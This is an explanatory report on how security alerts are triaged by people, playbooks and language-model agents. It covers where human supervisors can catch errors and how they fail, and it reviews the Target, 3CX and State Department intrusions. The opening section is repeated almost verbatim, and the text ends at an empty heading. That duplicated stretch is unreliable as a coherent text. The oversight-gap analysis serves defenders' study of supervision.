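# Human supervision of automated security alert triage and its effect on analyst skill and missed attacks

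## How security alerts are triaged and where people supervise the machine

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work starts with alerts, the short records that security software produces when activity matches a pattern attackers often leave. The great majority of alerts come from harmless activity. Alert triage means deciding whether to close each alert as harmless or escalate it for further investigation. Tier 1 analysts, the most junior, usually do this work. Tier 2 analysts investigate escalated alerts, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for attacks that raised no alert.

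Software does a growing share of the triage, at first by running fixed sequences of steps and more recently by using language models to investigate alerts and write verdicts. SOC analysts then spend less time on alerts and more on supervising the software. This shift changes which attacks they have a chance to notice and which skills they practise.

### One alert, handled three ways

Suppose an employee's account signs in to the company's email from London at 9:00 and from New York at 10:20. The cities are about 5,570 km apart, so one person would have had to travel at roughly 4,200 km/h to make both sign-ins. Security staff call this impossible travel, and it may mean that someone has stolen the employee's password.

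An alert begins with a detection rule. For example, the software company Elastic publishes a rule for Microsoft's sign-in service called *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*. It detects two successful sign-ins by one user within 90 minutes, from places at least 500 km apart, that imply a travel speed of 800 km/h or more. Rules like this run inside the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which stores an organisation's logs centrally and raises alerts from them.

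The rule measures the apparent locations of two internet addresses, which can be far from the employee. detection.fyi's *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, a copy of the rule with its notes, lists the usual harmless causes: a virtual private network (VPN) that routes traffic through another region, a mobile carrier that does the same, or a company desktop that runs in a distant data centre. Better rules remove some of these false alarms before anyone sees them. Microsoft reports cutting false positives for its own impossible-travel detection by almost 75%, partly by ignoring failed logins and known VPNs. A related Microsoft detection also checks whether a location is unusual for that user.

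The London and New York alert gets through the filters and reaches a tier 1 analyst. Thread, a maker of service-desk software, has published a procedure for this case. Under this procedure, the analyst first compares the odd address with the company's documented VPN ranges, then searches the last 90 days for the same alert on the same user. If an earlier alert was explained, the analyst has to confirm that the explanation still applies. The analyst then calls the employee on a number already on file, because an attacker may control any contact details in the suspect session. The analyst asks open questions, such as where the employee has signed in from today, and does not mention the two cities first. If the employee confirms the activity and the evidence fits, the analyst closes the alert and writes down why. If the employee denies it or cannot be reached in time, the analyst treats the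 case as a suspected account takeover.

Much of this is routine enough to script. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software runs playbooks, which are preset sequences of steps for particular kinds of alert, across several security tools. In *Impossible Traveler*, a playbook from the large security vendor Palo Alto Networks, the software collects the user name, times and addresses, computes the distance and time between logins, and compares the implied speed with a limit of 600 miles per hour. According to Palo Alto Networks, the verdict depends on that speed, a list of approved addresses and the reply from the user's manager, whom the software can email. The playbook does not block the addresses or disable the account unless the SOC turns those steps on.

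A playbook makes the same mistakes every time, so a careful reader can find them beforehand. An attacker who connects through an approved address will get past this one on every attempt. A manager can clear a stolen account by guessing that the employee is travelling. The speed limit is also a matter of judgment. Palo Alto Networks' *Impossible Traveler Response*, a related playbook, sets it at 400 miles per hour, so two sign-ins that imply a speed of 500 are suspicious under that playbook but not under this one.

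A triage agent is a language-model system that gathers evidence on an alert and gives a verdict itself. Given the London and New York alert, an agent might check whether the New York device was new, look at what the account did next, find a new rule forwarding the employee's mail to an outside address, and conclude that the alert is a real attack. Because its steps aren't fixed in advance, it might not check the mail rules if it were given the same alert again.

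Microsoft sells an agent of this type, the Security Alert Triage Agent. It does not accept impossible travel alerts, but it handles some related ones, such as an account compromised after a password spray (an attack that tries a few common passwords on many accounts). The agent starts work when the alert appears. It resolves the alert if it finds a false alarm and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it finds an attack. In both cases it records its reasoning, which an analyst can check only after it has reached a verdict.

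In automatic closure, a system closes an alert as harmless without a person looking at it. Some language-model tools only assist an analyst, answering questions or drafting text while the analyst decides.

### Counting misses and false alarms

The invented figures below describe a SOC that triages 10,000 alerts, of which 20 come from real attacks.

| | Real attack | Harmless activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
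| Escalated | 16 | 184 | 200 |
| Closed as harmless | 4 | 9,796 | 9,800 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is a real attack that someone or something closed as harmless. There are 4 here. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless activity flagged or escalated as an attack, and triage produced 184 of those. (The detection rules had already produced 9,980 by the same definition, which is why triage exists.)

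Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real attacks that triage escalates, here 80% (16 of 20). The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, here 8% (16 of 200). Prevalence is the share of alerts in a group that are real attacks. It is 0.2% in the incoming queue and about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,450, among closed alerts.

Overall accuracy is close to useless for judging alert triage. The triage in the table gets 98.1% of alerts right, but a machine that closed every alert without reading it would get 99.8% right and miss all 20 attacks.

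Real prevalence can be even lower. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, cites a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that prevalence, 100,000 alerts would contain 10 attacks. If the triage in the table kept its 80% sensitivity and escalated the same share of harmless alerts, it would escalate 8 of those attacks along with about 1,840 false alarms. Precision would fall from 8% to 0.4% solely because attacks are rarer, and the analyst would work through about 230 escalations for each real attack.

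An analyst who investigates a false alarm finds out that it was one, but nobody investigates a miss, so the SOC may learn of it only when the attacker triggers another alert or does damage. Other alerts get no verdict because nobody had time to open them. An attack among these is not strictly a miss, though the attacker benefits just as much. Ndichu and colleagues count these alerts separately, as the uninvestigated rate.

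### Three places for the supervisor

When software gives verdicts on alerts, a SOC has to decide where a person will check them. That choice determines which of the software's errors the person can catch, however skilled or careful they are.

One arrangement is for a person to approve each verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a tool along these lines, built by researchers who worked inside a SOC. The tool collects evidence from several systems and drafts the report, and the analyst makes the decision. In principle the analyst can catch all 4 misses and all 184 false alarms in the table, but this depends on looking past the summary. If the tool never fetched the record showing that the New York device was new, the analyst sees a case for closing the alert and nothing that contradicts it. Analysts must also spend time on all 10,000 alerts.

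Another arrangement takes much less of analysts' time because it shows them only what the machine escalates. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage by teams of language-model agents, describes an earlier system called AACT that imitates analysts' decisions, closing benign alerts itself and escalating critical ones. Microsoft's agent divides the work in much the same way. In the table, the analysts' load falls from 10,000 alerts to 200. From those 200, they can correct every false alarm but none of the misses. Even if they can reopen closed alerts, they have no particular reason to pick one that was a real attack. Analysts will also tend to judge the machine by the work they see. They see every day how many of its escalations are real (its precision) but hardly ever see what share of attacks it catches (its sensitivity), so they could think highly of a system that escalates very little and misses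 a good deal.

The remaining option is for a person to review a sample of alerts after closure. This can catch misses, but only late and only those in the sample. If a reviewer draws 200 of the 9,800 closed alerts at random, the chance that the sample includes any of the 4 misses is about 8%, so I would not count on this review to stop a particular intruder.

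## How security alerts are triaged and where people supervise the machine

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work starts with alerts, short records that security software produces when activity matches a pattern attackers often leave behind. The great majority of alerts come from harmless activity. Alert triage means deciding, for each alert, whether to close it as harmless or escalate it for further investigation. Tier 1 analysts, the most junior, usually do this work. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for attacks that raised no alert.

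Software does a growing share of the triage. At first it ran fixed sequences of steps, and more recently it has used language models that investigate an alert and write a verdict. People in the SOC then spend less time on alerts and more on supervising the software. This changes both the attacks they have a chance to notice and the skills they practise.

### One alert, handled three ways

Suppose an employee's account signs in to the company's email from London at 9:00 and from New York at 10:20. The cities are about 5,570 km apart, so one person would have had to travel at roughly 4,200 km/h. Security staff call this impossible travel, and it may mean someone has stolen the employee's password.

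An alert begins with a detection rule. For example, the software company Elastic publishes a rule for Microsoft's sign-in service called *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*. It flags two successful sign-ins by one user within 90 minutes, from places at least 500 km apart, at an implied speed of 800 km/h or more. Rules like this run inside the SIEM (security information and event management), the central system that stores an organisation's logs and raises alerts from them.

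The rule measures the apparent locations of two internet addresses, which can be far from the employee. detection.fyi's *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, a copy of the rule with its notes, lists the usual harmless causes: a virtual private network (VPN) that routes traffic through another region, a mobile carrier that does the same, or a company desktop that runs in a distant data centre. Better rules remove some of these false alarms before anyone sees them. Microsoft reports that it cut false positives from its own impossible-travel detection by almost 75%, partly by ignoring failed logins and suppressing VPN traffic. A related Microsoft detection also checks whether a location is unusual for the user.

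The London and New York alert passes the filters and reaches a tier 1 analyst. Thread, a maker of service-desk software, has published a procedure for this case. The analyst first compares the odd address with the company's documented VPN ranges, then searches the last 90 days for the same alert on the same user. The analyst has to confirm that any earlier explanation still applies. The analyst then calls the employee on a number already on file, because an attacker may control any contact details in the suspect session. The analyst asks open questions, such as where the employee has signed in from today, and does not mention the two cities first. If the employee confirms the activity and the evidence fits, the analyst closes the alert and records the reason. If the employee denies it or does not answer in time, the analyst treats the case as a suspected account takeover.

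Much of this is routine enough to script. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software runs preset steps on alerts across several security tools, and the sequence of steps for one kind of alert is called a playbook. In *Impossible Traveler*, a playbook from the large security vendor Palo Alto Networks, the software collects the user name, times and addresses, calculates the speed implied by the distance and time gap, and compares it with a limit of 600 miles per hour. According to Palo Alto Networks, the verdict depends on that speed, a list of approved addresses and the decision of the user's manager, which the software can request. The software does not automatically block the addresses or disable the account unless the SOC turns those steps on.

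A playbook makes the same mistakes every time, and a careful reader can find many of them before it runs. An attacker who connects through an approved address may get past this playbook on every attempt, and a manager who guesses that the employee is travelling can clear a stolen account. The speed limit is also a matter of judgement. Palo Alto Networks' *Impossible Traveler Response*, a related playbook, sets it at 400 miles per hour, so it would flag two sign-ins that imply 500 miles per hour, which this playbook would treat as ordinary.

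A triage agent is a language-model system that gathers evidence on an alert and gives its own verdict, without needing its steps fixed in advance. Given the London and New York alert, an agent might check whether the New York device was new, look at what the account did next, find a recently created rule forwarding the employee's mail to an outside address, and conclude that the attack is real. Given the same alert on another day, it might not check the mail rules.

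Microsoft offers an agent of this type, the Security Alert Triage Agent. It does not accept impossible travel alerts, but it handles some related ones, such as those for an account compromised after a password spray (an attack that tries a few common passwords on many accounts). The agent starts work when an alert appears, resolves the alert if it judges it a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges it an attack. It records its reasoning in both cases, so an analyst can check how it reached a verdict, but only afterwards.

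Automatic closure means that a system closes an alert as harmless without a person looking at it. Some language-model tools are only assistants that answer an analyst's questions or draft text, while the analyst makes the decision.

### Counting misses and false alarms

The invented figures below describe a SOC that triages 10,000 alerts, of which 20 come from real attacks.

| | Real attack | Harmless activity | Total |
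|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 16 | 184 | 200 |
| Closed as harmless | 4 | 9,796 | 9,800 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is a real attack that a person or a machine closed as harmless. There are 4 here. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless activity that a person or a machine flagged or escalated as an attack, and triage produced 184 of those. (The detection rules had already produced 9,980 by the same definition, which is why triage exists.)

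Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real attacks that triage escalates, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, here 16 of 200, or 8%. Prevalence is the share of all alerts in a group that are real attacks. It is 0.2% in the incoming queue and about 0.04%, or one in 2,450, among closed alerts.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging triage because so few alerts are attacks. The triage in the table gets 98.1% of alerts right, but closing every alert unread would get 99.8% right and miss all 20 attacks.

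Real prevalence can be even lower. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, cites a measurement from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that prevalence, 100,000 alerts would contain 10 attacks. If the triage in the table kept its 80% sensitivity and escalated the same share of harmless alerts, it would escalate 8 of those attacks along with about 1,840 false alarms. Precision would fall from 8% to 0.4% solely because attacks were rarer, and the analyst would work through about 230 escalations for each real attack.

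Analysts discover false alarms by investigating them, but nobody investigates a miss, so the SOC may learn of it only when the attacker trips another alert or does some damage. Other alerts get no verdict because nobody had time to open them. Ndichu and colleagues count these separately, as the uninvestigated rate. An attack among them is not strictly a miss, though the attacker benefits just as much.

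### Where the supervisor stands

A SOC that uses software to give verdicts on alerts has to decide where in the process a person will check them. That decision limits which of the software's errors even a skilled, diligent person can catch.

In one arrangement, a person approves each verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a tool of this kind, built by researchers who worked inside a SOC. It collects evidence from several systems and drafts the report, and the analyst makes the decision. In principle, an analyst who approves every verdict can catch all 4 misses and all 184 false alarms in the table, but this depends on checking more than the summary. If the tool never fetched the record showing that the New York device was new, the analyst sees a convincing case for closing the alert and nothing that contradicts it. Approval also takes a lot of time, since someone must still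 review all 10,000 alerts.

Showing analysts only what the machine escalates gives them much less work. In the table, their load falls from 10,000 alerts to 200. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage by teams of language-model agents, describes an earlier system called AACT that imitates analysts' decisions, closing benign alerts itself and escalating critical ones. Microsoft's agent divides the work in much the same way. From those 200 alerts alone, analysts can correct every false alarm but none of the misses. They may be free to reopen closed alerts, but they have no particular reason to pick one that was a missed attack. They will also tend to judge the machine by the work they see, which shows them its precision every day but its sensitivity hardly ever. A system that escalates very little and misses many attacks could therefore earn an excellent reputation.

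A person can also review a sample of alerts after closure. This can catch missed attacks, but only late and only if they are in the sample. If a reviewer draws 200 of the 9,800 closed alerts at random, the chance that the sample contains any of the 4 misses is about 8%, so sampling is a poor way to stop a particular intruder. It is better at exposing recurring faults, because a reviewer can spot bad reasoning even when the closure was correct. For example, an agent might call every foreign address a VPN and usually be right. False alarms are among the escalated alerts, so a SOC that samples its closures still needs someone to review the escalations.

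A SOC can choose among these arrangements by type of alert. *Humans and Automation*, a review of research on SOC automation, recommends more autonomy for well-defined processes and less severe threats, with analysts in charge of ambiguous ones. The advice is sensible but can be hard to apply. An impossible travel alert, for example, has a well-defined procedure, but its meaning is ambiguous until someone reaches the employee.

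*Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) reports a survey of 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. Respondents favoured work that was either entirely human or fully automated, and showed little desire for collaboration between people and automation. The survey measured stated preferences, not which arrangement catches more attacks, but it suggests that many analysts would rather not spend all day approving a machine's verdicts.

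### How supervision fails

A supervisor who is well placed to catch an error can still let it through. Four problems are easy to confuse here, but they need different remedies.

Automation bias means following a machine's verdict instead of judging the evidence oneself. For example, an analyst sees that the New York address does not belong to a company VPN, but still approves the closure after reading the agent's note, "VPN, harmless". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of this bias from aviation and monitoring tasks: overlooking problems that the system fails to flag, and acting on wrong advice. In triage, accepting a false "harmless" verdict can mean missing an attack, and accepting a false "attack" verdict can lock an innocent employee out.

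Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate warrants. For example, an analyst might approve forty closures in a row without opening a single sign-in log. The analyst's mistake is failing to look at the evidence, not misjudging it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes older research as showing that people give less attention to the channels that a machine covers. Some reduction in checking is reasonable, since a machine that errs once in 2,450 closures needs less checking than one that errs once in ten. But a SOC has to know the error rate to decide how much checking is enough.

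Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a correct alarm. After fifty impossible-travel alerts caused by VPNs, an analyst might close the fifty-first without phoning anyone, even though this one was caused by an attacker. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, warns that frequent false positives desensitise analysts to genuine alerts. Telling people to be more sceptical of the machine, the usual remedy for over-reliance, could make this failure worse.

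Skill loss means that analysts become less able to do a task unaided, or never learn to do it, because a machine does it for them. For example, if the agent goes offline for a day, a tier 1 analyst who has never traced a sign-in by hand may be unable to tell the company's VPN from an intruder. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) connects skill loss with over-reliance on automation. Skill loss builds up more slowly than the other three, and a SOC might not notice it until it needs the skill.

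The main account of automation bias and complacency in SOC research is a scoping review, which maps what a literature covers. For *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) searched four databases and narrowed 599 articles to 48. They treat the two problems largely as one, in which analysts become over-reliant on automation, "failing to seek confirmatory or contradictory information". That phrase fits complacency best because it concerns evidence the analyst never looked for, and it fits less well when an analyst saw the contradictory evidence and approved closing the alert anyway.

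The review ends with a list of requirements for SOC tools. Two of them are that a tool disclose its track record over time and state its confidence in each recommendation. The track record helps a supervisor judge how much checking the tool needs overall, and the confidence figure helps them choose which verdicts to check first. Other requirements are that tools justify their recommendations and show the options they rejected. These requirements are proposals drawn from the literature. A thematic review cannot show how often analysts defer to a wrong verdict or how much the proposed features would reduce this.

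Tilbury and Flowerday want tools to compete on low false positive rates, while accepting that SOCs cannot tolerate false negatives. That is fair for a detection tool that overwhelms analysts with false alarms, but it calls for some caution with triage systems. A triage system can achieve very few false alarms just by escalating fewer alerts, and without a measurement of sensitivity, nobody could distinguish this from more accurate triage.

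### How far automation had spread by 2026

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. It found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used them outside one, which often means that individual analysts use a tool with no agreed way to check its output.

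*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers security work more broadly. Its sample was 536 people, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*. Active use of AI rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. Among users, 27% described their deployment as mature production and 7% (about 5% of all respondents) as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. A much larger share, 37%, expressed confidence in AI decisions on alert triage without human involvement.

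Bromiley found that 25% of respondents tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught. About half (52%) ran periodic reviews, and 41% ran AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems. Most of these teams therefore don't regularly measure how many attacks their AI misses, which they would need to know to decide how closely to supervise it.

Estimates of the number of alerts vary widely. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports more than 3,000 a day for enterprises, and SANS, summarising the same paper, calculates that 4,500 alerts at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day, which at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, or two analysts' shifts. A typical SOC has ten full-time staff (SANS, 2025). A team that size could, at least on paper, triage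 100 alerts a day without automation, but not thousands.

Many alerts get no human attention. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a Dropzone AI survey which found that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* gives 63%, from a Vectra AI survey. If those figures are even roughly right, the fair comparison for an automated system is often no review at all, and a system with 80% sensitivity is a large improvement on that.

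Most adoption figures come from surveys like these, many of them by vendors. Dropzone AI and Vectra AI both sell to SOCs. Kohgadai's survey comes from Prophet Security, another vendor, where Bromiley also works, and TandemTrace sponsored Fuchs's paper. All four companies benefit when alert queues are crowded. The adoption figures are similar: 36% with a defined workflow in Crowley's survey, 39% in full production in Dropzone's, and 40% running AI in the SOC in Kohgadai's. But the surveys asked different questions, and a yes to any of them could mean anything from a chatbot that drafts reports to an agent that closes alerts without a person seeing them.

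## Correct alerts that people dismissed: Target in 2013 and 3CX in 2023

Distrusting a correct alarm can do as much harm as automation bias. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target raised alerts about malware on one of its servers more than two weeks before the company confirmed the break-in. In March 2023, the phone-software company 3CX spent a week treating correct alerts about its own program as false alarms. Three months later, by contrast, analysts at the US State Department followed up an alert from a rule that had produced false alarms before, and uncovered an espionage campaign.

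### Target, November and December 2013

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives a chronology of the breach. The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its own forensic work.

The attackers began with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. They reportedly stole Fazio's login details with malware sent by email, and entered Target's network on 12 November. From 15 November they tested card-stealing malware on a small number of cash registers, and by 30 November it was on most of Target's registers. The malware copied card data from a register's memory before the data was encrypted.

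To get the data out through Target's firewall, the attackers installed three variants of a second kind of malware on a company server on 30 November, and updated it twice around midnight on 2–3 December. Target's malware detection system, made by the security company FireEye, raised an urgent alert at each installation. Symantec's antivirus software had already detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. The attackers began moving card data out on 2 December, so Target had about two days after FireEye's first alerts to act before losing any data.

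Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a Target security team in Bangalore received the alerts of 30 November and sent them to headquarters in Minneapolis, as summarised in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*. Headquarters took no immediate action. Over the next two weeks the attackers collected 11 GB of data on a server in Russia, moving it between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it in daytime traffic. On 12 December the Justice Department told Target about suspicious activity on cards used in its stores. Target confirmed the intrusion on 15 December, removed the malware from nearly all its registers that day, and told the public on 19 December. The thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people.

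Target's spokeswoman, Molly Snyder, acknowledged that its team had evaluated a small amount of the logged activity, "acted upon" it, and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". The claim that the team acted seems to contradict its decision not to follow up immediately, unless the action was only to pass the alerts from Bangalore to Minneapolis.

Target's systems logged more than a billion events on an average day, according to chief financial officer John Mulligan's testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). He said software cut these to a few hundred for the SOC, whose analysts opened dozens of cases. If "a few hundred" means 300, the analysts received about 1,200 events from 30 November to 3 December, including about five FireEye alerts on this malware.

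Those alerts carried the generic label "malware.binary". Two outside experts with experience of FireEye, Shane Shook and John Strand, told reporters that analysts seldom get excited about this label because it gives little information. They guessed that Target received hundreds of such alerts a day, which fits Mulligan's figure only if FireEye produced most of what the SOC saw.

The committee's staff wrote that Target's team did not react to the alarms, but Target maintains that the team evaluated them. The failure was complacency if analysts never opened the alerts, or distrust of a correct alarm if they opened them and judged them harmless or minor. The committee's staff raised the possibility that frequent alarms had led analysts to see a false positive. Several accounts agree on the FireEye alerts, but their agreement adds little evidence because they all draw on the same Businessweek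 investigation.

In either version, Target's security tools detected the attack, but triage failed. Authority to act may also have been a problem, since Mulligan told the Senate Commerce Committee that parts of data security reported to several executives. But none of these accounts describes an analyst who wanted to disconnect the server and lacked permission.

### Would automatic deletion have stopped the breach?

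Businessweek claimed that software could have stopped the theft without human involvement, and MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) repeats the claim. FireEye's system could delete malware as soon as it detected any, but Target's security team had turned that option off, according to two people who audited the system's performance after the breach.

Shook and Strand said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also turned deletion off, because the system sometimes mistook ordinary data for malware and could halt a company's email and web traffic. Edward Kiledjian, head of information security at Bombardier Aerospace, another FireEye customer, told the magazine that security teams typically want to make the last decision themselves, which puts pressure on them to find and clean infected computers quickly.

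Automatic deletion would probably have helped Target. If it had worked on 30 November, it would have blocked the attackers' route for sending out stolen data two days before they used it. But the card-stealing malware was already on most of the registers, and the attackers still had access to the network. They updated their tools twice within days, so they would probably have noticed the loss and tried again, perhaps with a version that FireEye's system did not recognise. Deletion would then have delayed them, and Target would have needed an analyst to investigate during the delay how the malware had reached the server. An analyst who distrusts an alert marked "malware.binary" may be even less inclined to pursue one marked as already dealt with.

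Deletion has costs on days without a breach, when it can interrupt legitimate business. Suppose, for illustration, that it did so once a day. Target recorded $61 million in costs from the breach in the fourth quarter of 2013. If deletion prevented one such breach every year, it would save money as long as the average interruption cost less than about $167,000. If it prevented one every ten years, the limit would be about $17,000. A lost email attachment costs far less than either figure, but a halt to web traffic at a large retailer in the week after Thanksgiving could cost much more.

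Banks and credit unions also bore losses, which Senator Claire McCaskill put at about $200 million at the hearing. Including those losses raises the limit for one breach a year from $167,000 to about $715,000. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore turn deletion off more readily than its customers' banks would like.

A less disruptive kind of automation might have worked. Two separate products had flagged the same server within a few days, one of them repeatedly. Software that moved a server up the queue after repeated alerts from different products could have put this one near the top without deleting anything. A false alarm would have taken some analyst time but not interrupted email. This approach would still have depended on an analyst in Minneapolis taking the case seriously.

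### 3CX, March 2023

3CX makes software for business calls and video meetings, and it claimed 600,000 customer companies with 12 million daily users. In March 2023, attackers used its desktop program in a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with a supplier's product to reach the supplier's customers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2023) reported that the malicious activity came from legitimately signed copies of the program. A valid digital signature indicates that a file was signed with the supplier's key and has not been altered since, but the file could already have been malicious when the supplier signed it.

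According to IT Supply Chain's *SmoothOperator*, the security company SentinelOne, whose product monitors employees' computers, began to see a spike in detections of suspicious behaviour by 3CX's app on 22 March. That day a customer posted about the alerts on 3CX's forum and asked whether other antivirus products were also flagging the app, which was a sensible question about a suspected false alarm. Citing the forum thread, Goodin (2023) reported in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that 3CX's support team knew of the detections and did nothing for a week.

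On 29 March security researchers published evidence of the attack, including signs that intruders were operating some of the infected machines by hand. By the next day 3CX had posted a security alert advising customers to uninstall the desktop program and use the web version.

Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, denied that the company had ignored the alerts. In an email to The Register, excerpted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), Galea said the company had checked the program on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus scanners. The scanners found no threat, so 3CX "considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive", which Galea called "not unusual" for internet phone software. The company checked again a few days later and got the same result.

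3CX did triage the alert, but with a poor test. SentinelOne's product had reacted to the program's behaviour while it ran. Most antivirus scanners on a site like VirusTotal examine the file itself and can easily miss new malicious code inside a signed program. Running the same test again added very little. 3CX would have learned more by asking SentinelOne which behaviour had triggered the detection, then checking whether the program had any reason to behave that way.

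Detection also worked in this case, at least for SentinelOne's customers. Customers could block the program on their own computers, but they could not inspect how 3CX had built it. 3CX could withdraw the program but lacked SentinelOne's data on what the program was doing on customers' machines. Customers who waited for 3CX's opinion were in effect leaving triage to the company that had the most to lose if the alerts were correct.

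Automatic action by security products protected some 3CX customers, and it did not have to wait for 3CX to accept that the alerts were correct. Sonic Internet + Voice's *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert* (2023), a notice from a phone and internet provider to its customers, reports that security products had in many cases uninstalled the program. Alvarez (2023), in *3cx*, wrote on a mailing list for people who run phone services that one product, Cortex XDR, had blocked it. These are anecdotes, and they don't show how many customers escaped harm this way.

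In the same week, Microsoft's Defender security software wrongly classified many links to Zoom meetings as malicious. Ullrich, the dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, cited the Zoom and 3CX alerts together as an example of what security teams face. Both concerned well-known communication software that employees used every day. A company that automatically blocked everything its security products flagged that week could have stopped the 3CX attack but also cut its staff off from their meetings.

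### The State Department, June 2023

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes a case in which analysts pursued a doubtful alert. The Board was a US government panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the Board links to the Chinese government, had obtained one of Microsoft's cryptographic signing keys. The group used the key to forge the tokens that Microsoft's email service accepts as proof that a user has signed in. From mid-May 2023 or earlier, it used them to access mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts.

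The State Department's SOC had written its own detection rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", which analysed a mailbox access log to spot applications that departed from their usual pattern. The SOC noticed anomalies on 15 June and received several alerts from the rule the next day. The activity could have passed for normal, and the rule had produced false positives before. The analysts investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June, the Friday before a holiday weekend. By 19 June they had confirmed that an intruder had accessed six accounts, some belonging to staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

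State's analysts did not at first grasp how serious the intrusion was, and triaged it as a moderate-level event. Microsoft initially suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and gave the intrusion its highest urgency rating only on 27 June. State's triage succeeded because the analysts kept the case open long enough for someone to find the cause.

The main failure at the other victims was in detection. State could write its rule only because it had paid for a premium Microsoft licence that included the mailbox log. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that few if any other victims had this licence, and was told that few organisations analysed the log in detail. The Commerce Department's analysts had no alert to investigate, and the department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Records later showed that the intruder had first accessed its data on 6 June, but Commerce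 could not fully reconstruct the earlier activity because it lacked the premium logs at the time.

The State Department also lacked the authority to end the intrusion itself, because the stolen key belonged to Microsoft. The intruder accessed six more of the department's accounts between 21 and 24 June, after the analysts had confirmed the attack. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, according to the Board's timeline, and was still clearing credentials derived from it around 27 June.

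An automatic lock on any mailbox that triggered the rule might have limited the damage, but it would also have locked diplomats out of their email whenever the rule was wrong. Automatic closure could have been much worse. If analysts had closed most earlier Big Yellow Taxi alerts as false positives, a system like AACT, which learns from analysts' decisions, could have learned to close the June alerts too.

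### What the delays leave out

| Case | First alert or anomaly | Main step to contain the attack | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Around 28 November 2013 (Symantec) | Target removed malware from nearly all registers, 15 December | About 17 |
| 3CX | 22 March 2023 | 3CX posted a security alert, by 30 March | About 8 |
| State Department | 15 June 2023 | Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, 24 June | 9 |

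State's case took about as long as 3CX's, even though its analysts reported the problem within a day. Their triage was still very valuable, because Microsoft had not detected the theft of its key and began investigating only when State contacted it. But an organisation that depends on a supplier can control only how quickly it triages alerts, not how quickly an attack is contained.

These delays come from incidents that people chose to study because of how they turned out. Dismissed alerts that were harmless don't lead to public investigations, and nobody can study a missed attack that remains undiscovered. At 300 events a day, Target's SOC received about 9,000 between the attackers' arrival on 12 November and the Justice Department's call. Nobody can calculate a miss rate without knowing how many of those events belonged to real attacks and how many of the attacks the analysts escalated.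 The breach could have happened whether the SOC usually caught 99% of attacks or only half.

The cases also cannot show how much a history of false alarms contributed to the dismissals. Measuring this effect requires an experiment in which researchers vary the false-alarm rate and keep the rest of the task the same.

The same selection makes the State Department look better. Its detection rule, Big Yellow Taxi, is famous for the alerts of June 2023, but the rule's value also depends on how many hours analysts had spent on its false positives before then. Losing an afternoon a month would have been well worth it, but if the rule wasted an afternoon a day, a smaller SOC might reasonably have switched it off by May.

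## False alarms and rare attacks: a controlled experiment on triage

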